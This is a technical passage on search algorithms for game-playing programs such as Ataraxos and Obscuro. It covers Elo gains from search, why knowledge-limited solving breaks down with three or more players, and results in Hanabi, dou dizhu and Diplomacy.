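Most of the program's strength came from training. The network alone was rated 2095 on the Elo scale, which measures relative playing strength, and search raised the rating to 2218. Search needed a term that keeps the new strategy close to the network's. Without it, the rating fell to 1733, far below the network alone. Replacing the learned beliefs with those for a randomly moving opponent lowered the rating by about 70 points.

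The March 2026 account of Obscuro describes Fog of War chess as the largest turn-based zero-sum game, by amount of hidden information, in which a program had reached superhuman strength. It also describes the game as the largest zero-sum game to which anyone had successfully applied search with hidden information. Ataraxos had already passed both records in November 2025. Obscuro's search builds a subgame and keeps improving its solution for as long as time allows, while Ataraxos's search makes one update, so extra computing time eventually stops helping Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues suggest adding ideas from knowledge-limited solving to remove this limit.

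### What changes with more players

The safety results for knowledge-limited solving apply to two-player zero-sum games, and the argument for pruning fails with a third player. In the earlier example with four states *w*, *a*, *b* and *c*, player 1 confuses *w* with *a*, player 2 confuses *a* with *b*, and player 3 confuses *b* with *c*. If player 1 resolves at {*w*, *a*}, the order-2 set is {*w*, *a*, *b*}, so the program would discard *c*. But player 2 may respond to the change at *a* by playing differently at both *a* and *b*. Player 3 then faces a new situation at *b* and may change her play at both *b* and *c*. Freezing player 1's strategy outside her information set no longer stops the effects from spreading, because her opponents also respond to each other.

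Extra players also tend to make the order-2 set larger. In three-player Kuhn poker, it already contains all 24 deals. A player who holds the 1 could optimise her play for six of them and freeze it for the other 18, but she would risk overcorrection without pruning any deals. If she used the unfrozen variant, she would be solving the whole public subgame.

The same happens in six-player hold'em. In any deal, a player's two cards can be in at most two opponents' hands, so at least three of her five opponents hold cards compatible with her hand. Each of those opponents has an information set that connects the deal to hers. The order-2 set therefore contains all 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> deals. Six-player poker is manageable because its beliefs can be described compactly, not because distant histories can be ignored.

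Update-equivalent search does not depend on a short chain of knowledge, and its improvement theorem for common-payoff games holds for any number of players. Sokota and colleagues used it to set new records in Hanabi with two, three, four and five players. In each version, the average score rose as more players used search. When all five players searched, they got a perfect score in 58% of 10,000 games.

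The method was also tested on *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player competes against a team of two. Ataraxos beat the previous best program by an average of 0.199 points per deal, and its own network without search by 0.107. The two teammates chose their actions separately. The improvement theorem does not cover this game, because the players do not all have the same payoff.

None of these tests involved three or more players who each played for themselves. The closest example that Sokota and colleagues mention is Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which successful programs have used a similar search. But when players cannot negotiate, the only hidden information is the orders they all write at the same time, so Diplomacy does not test how well the method handles large common-knowledge sets.
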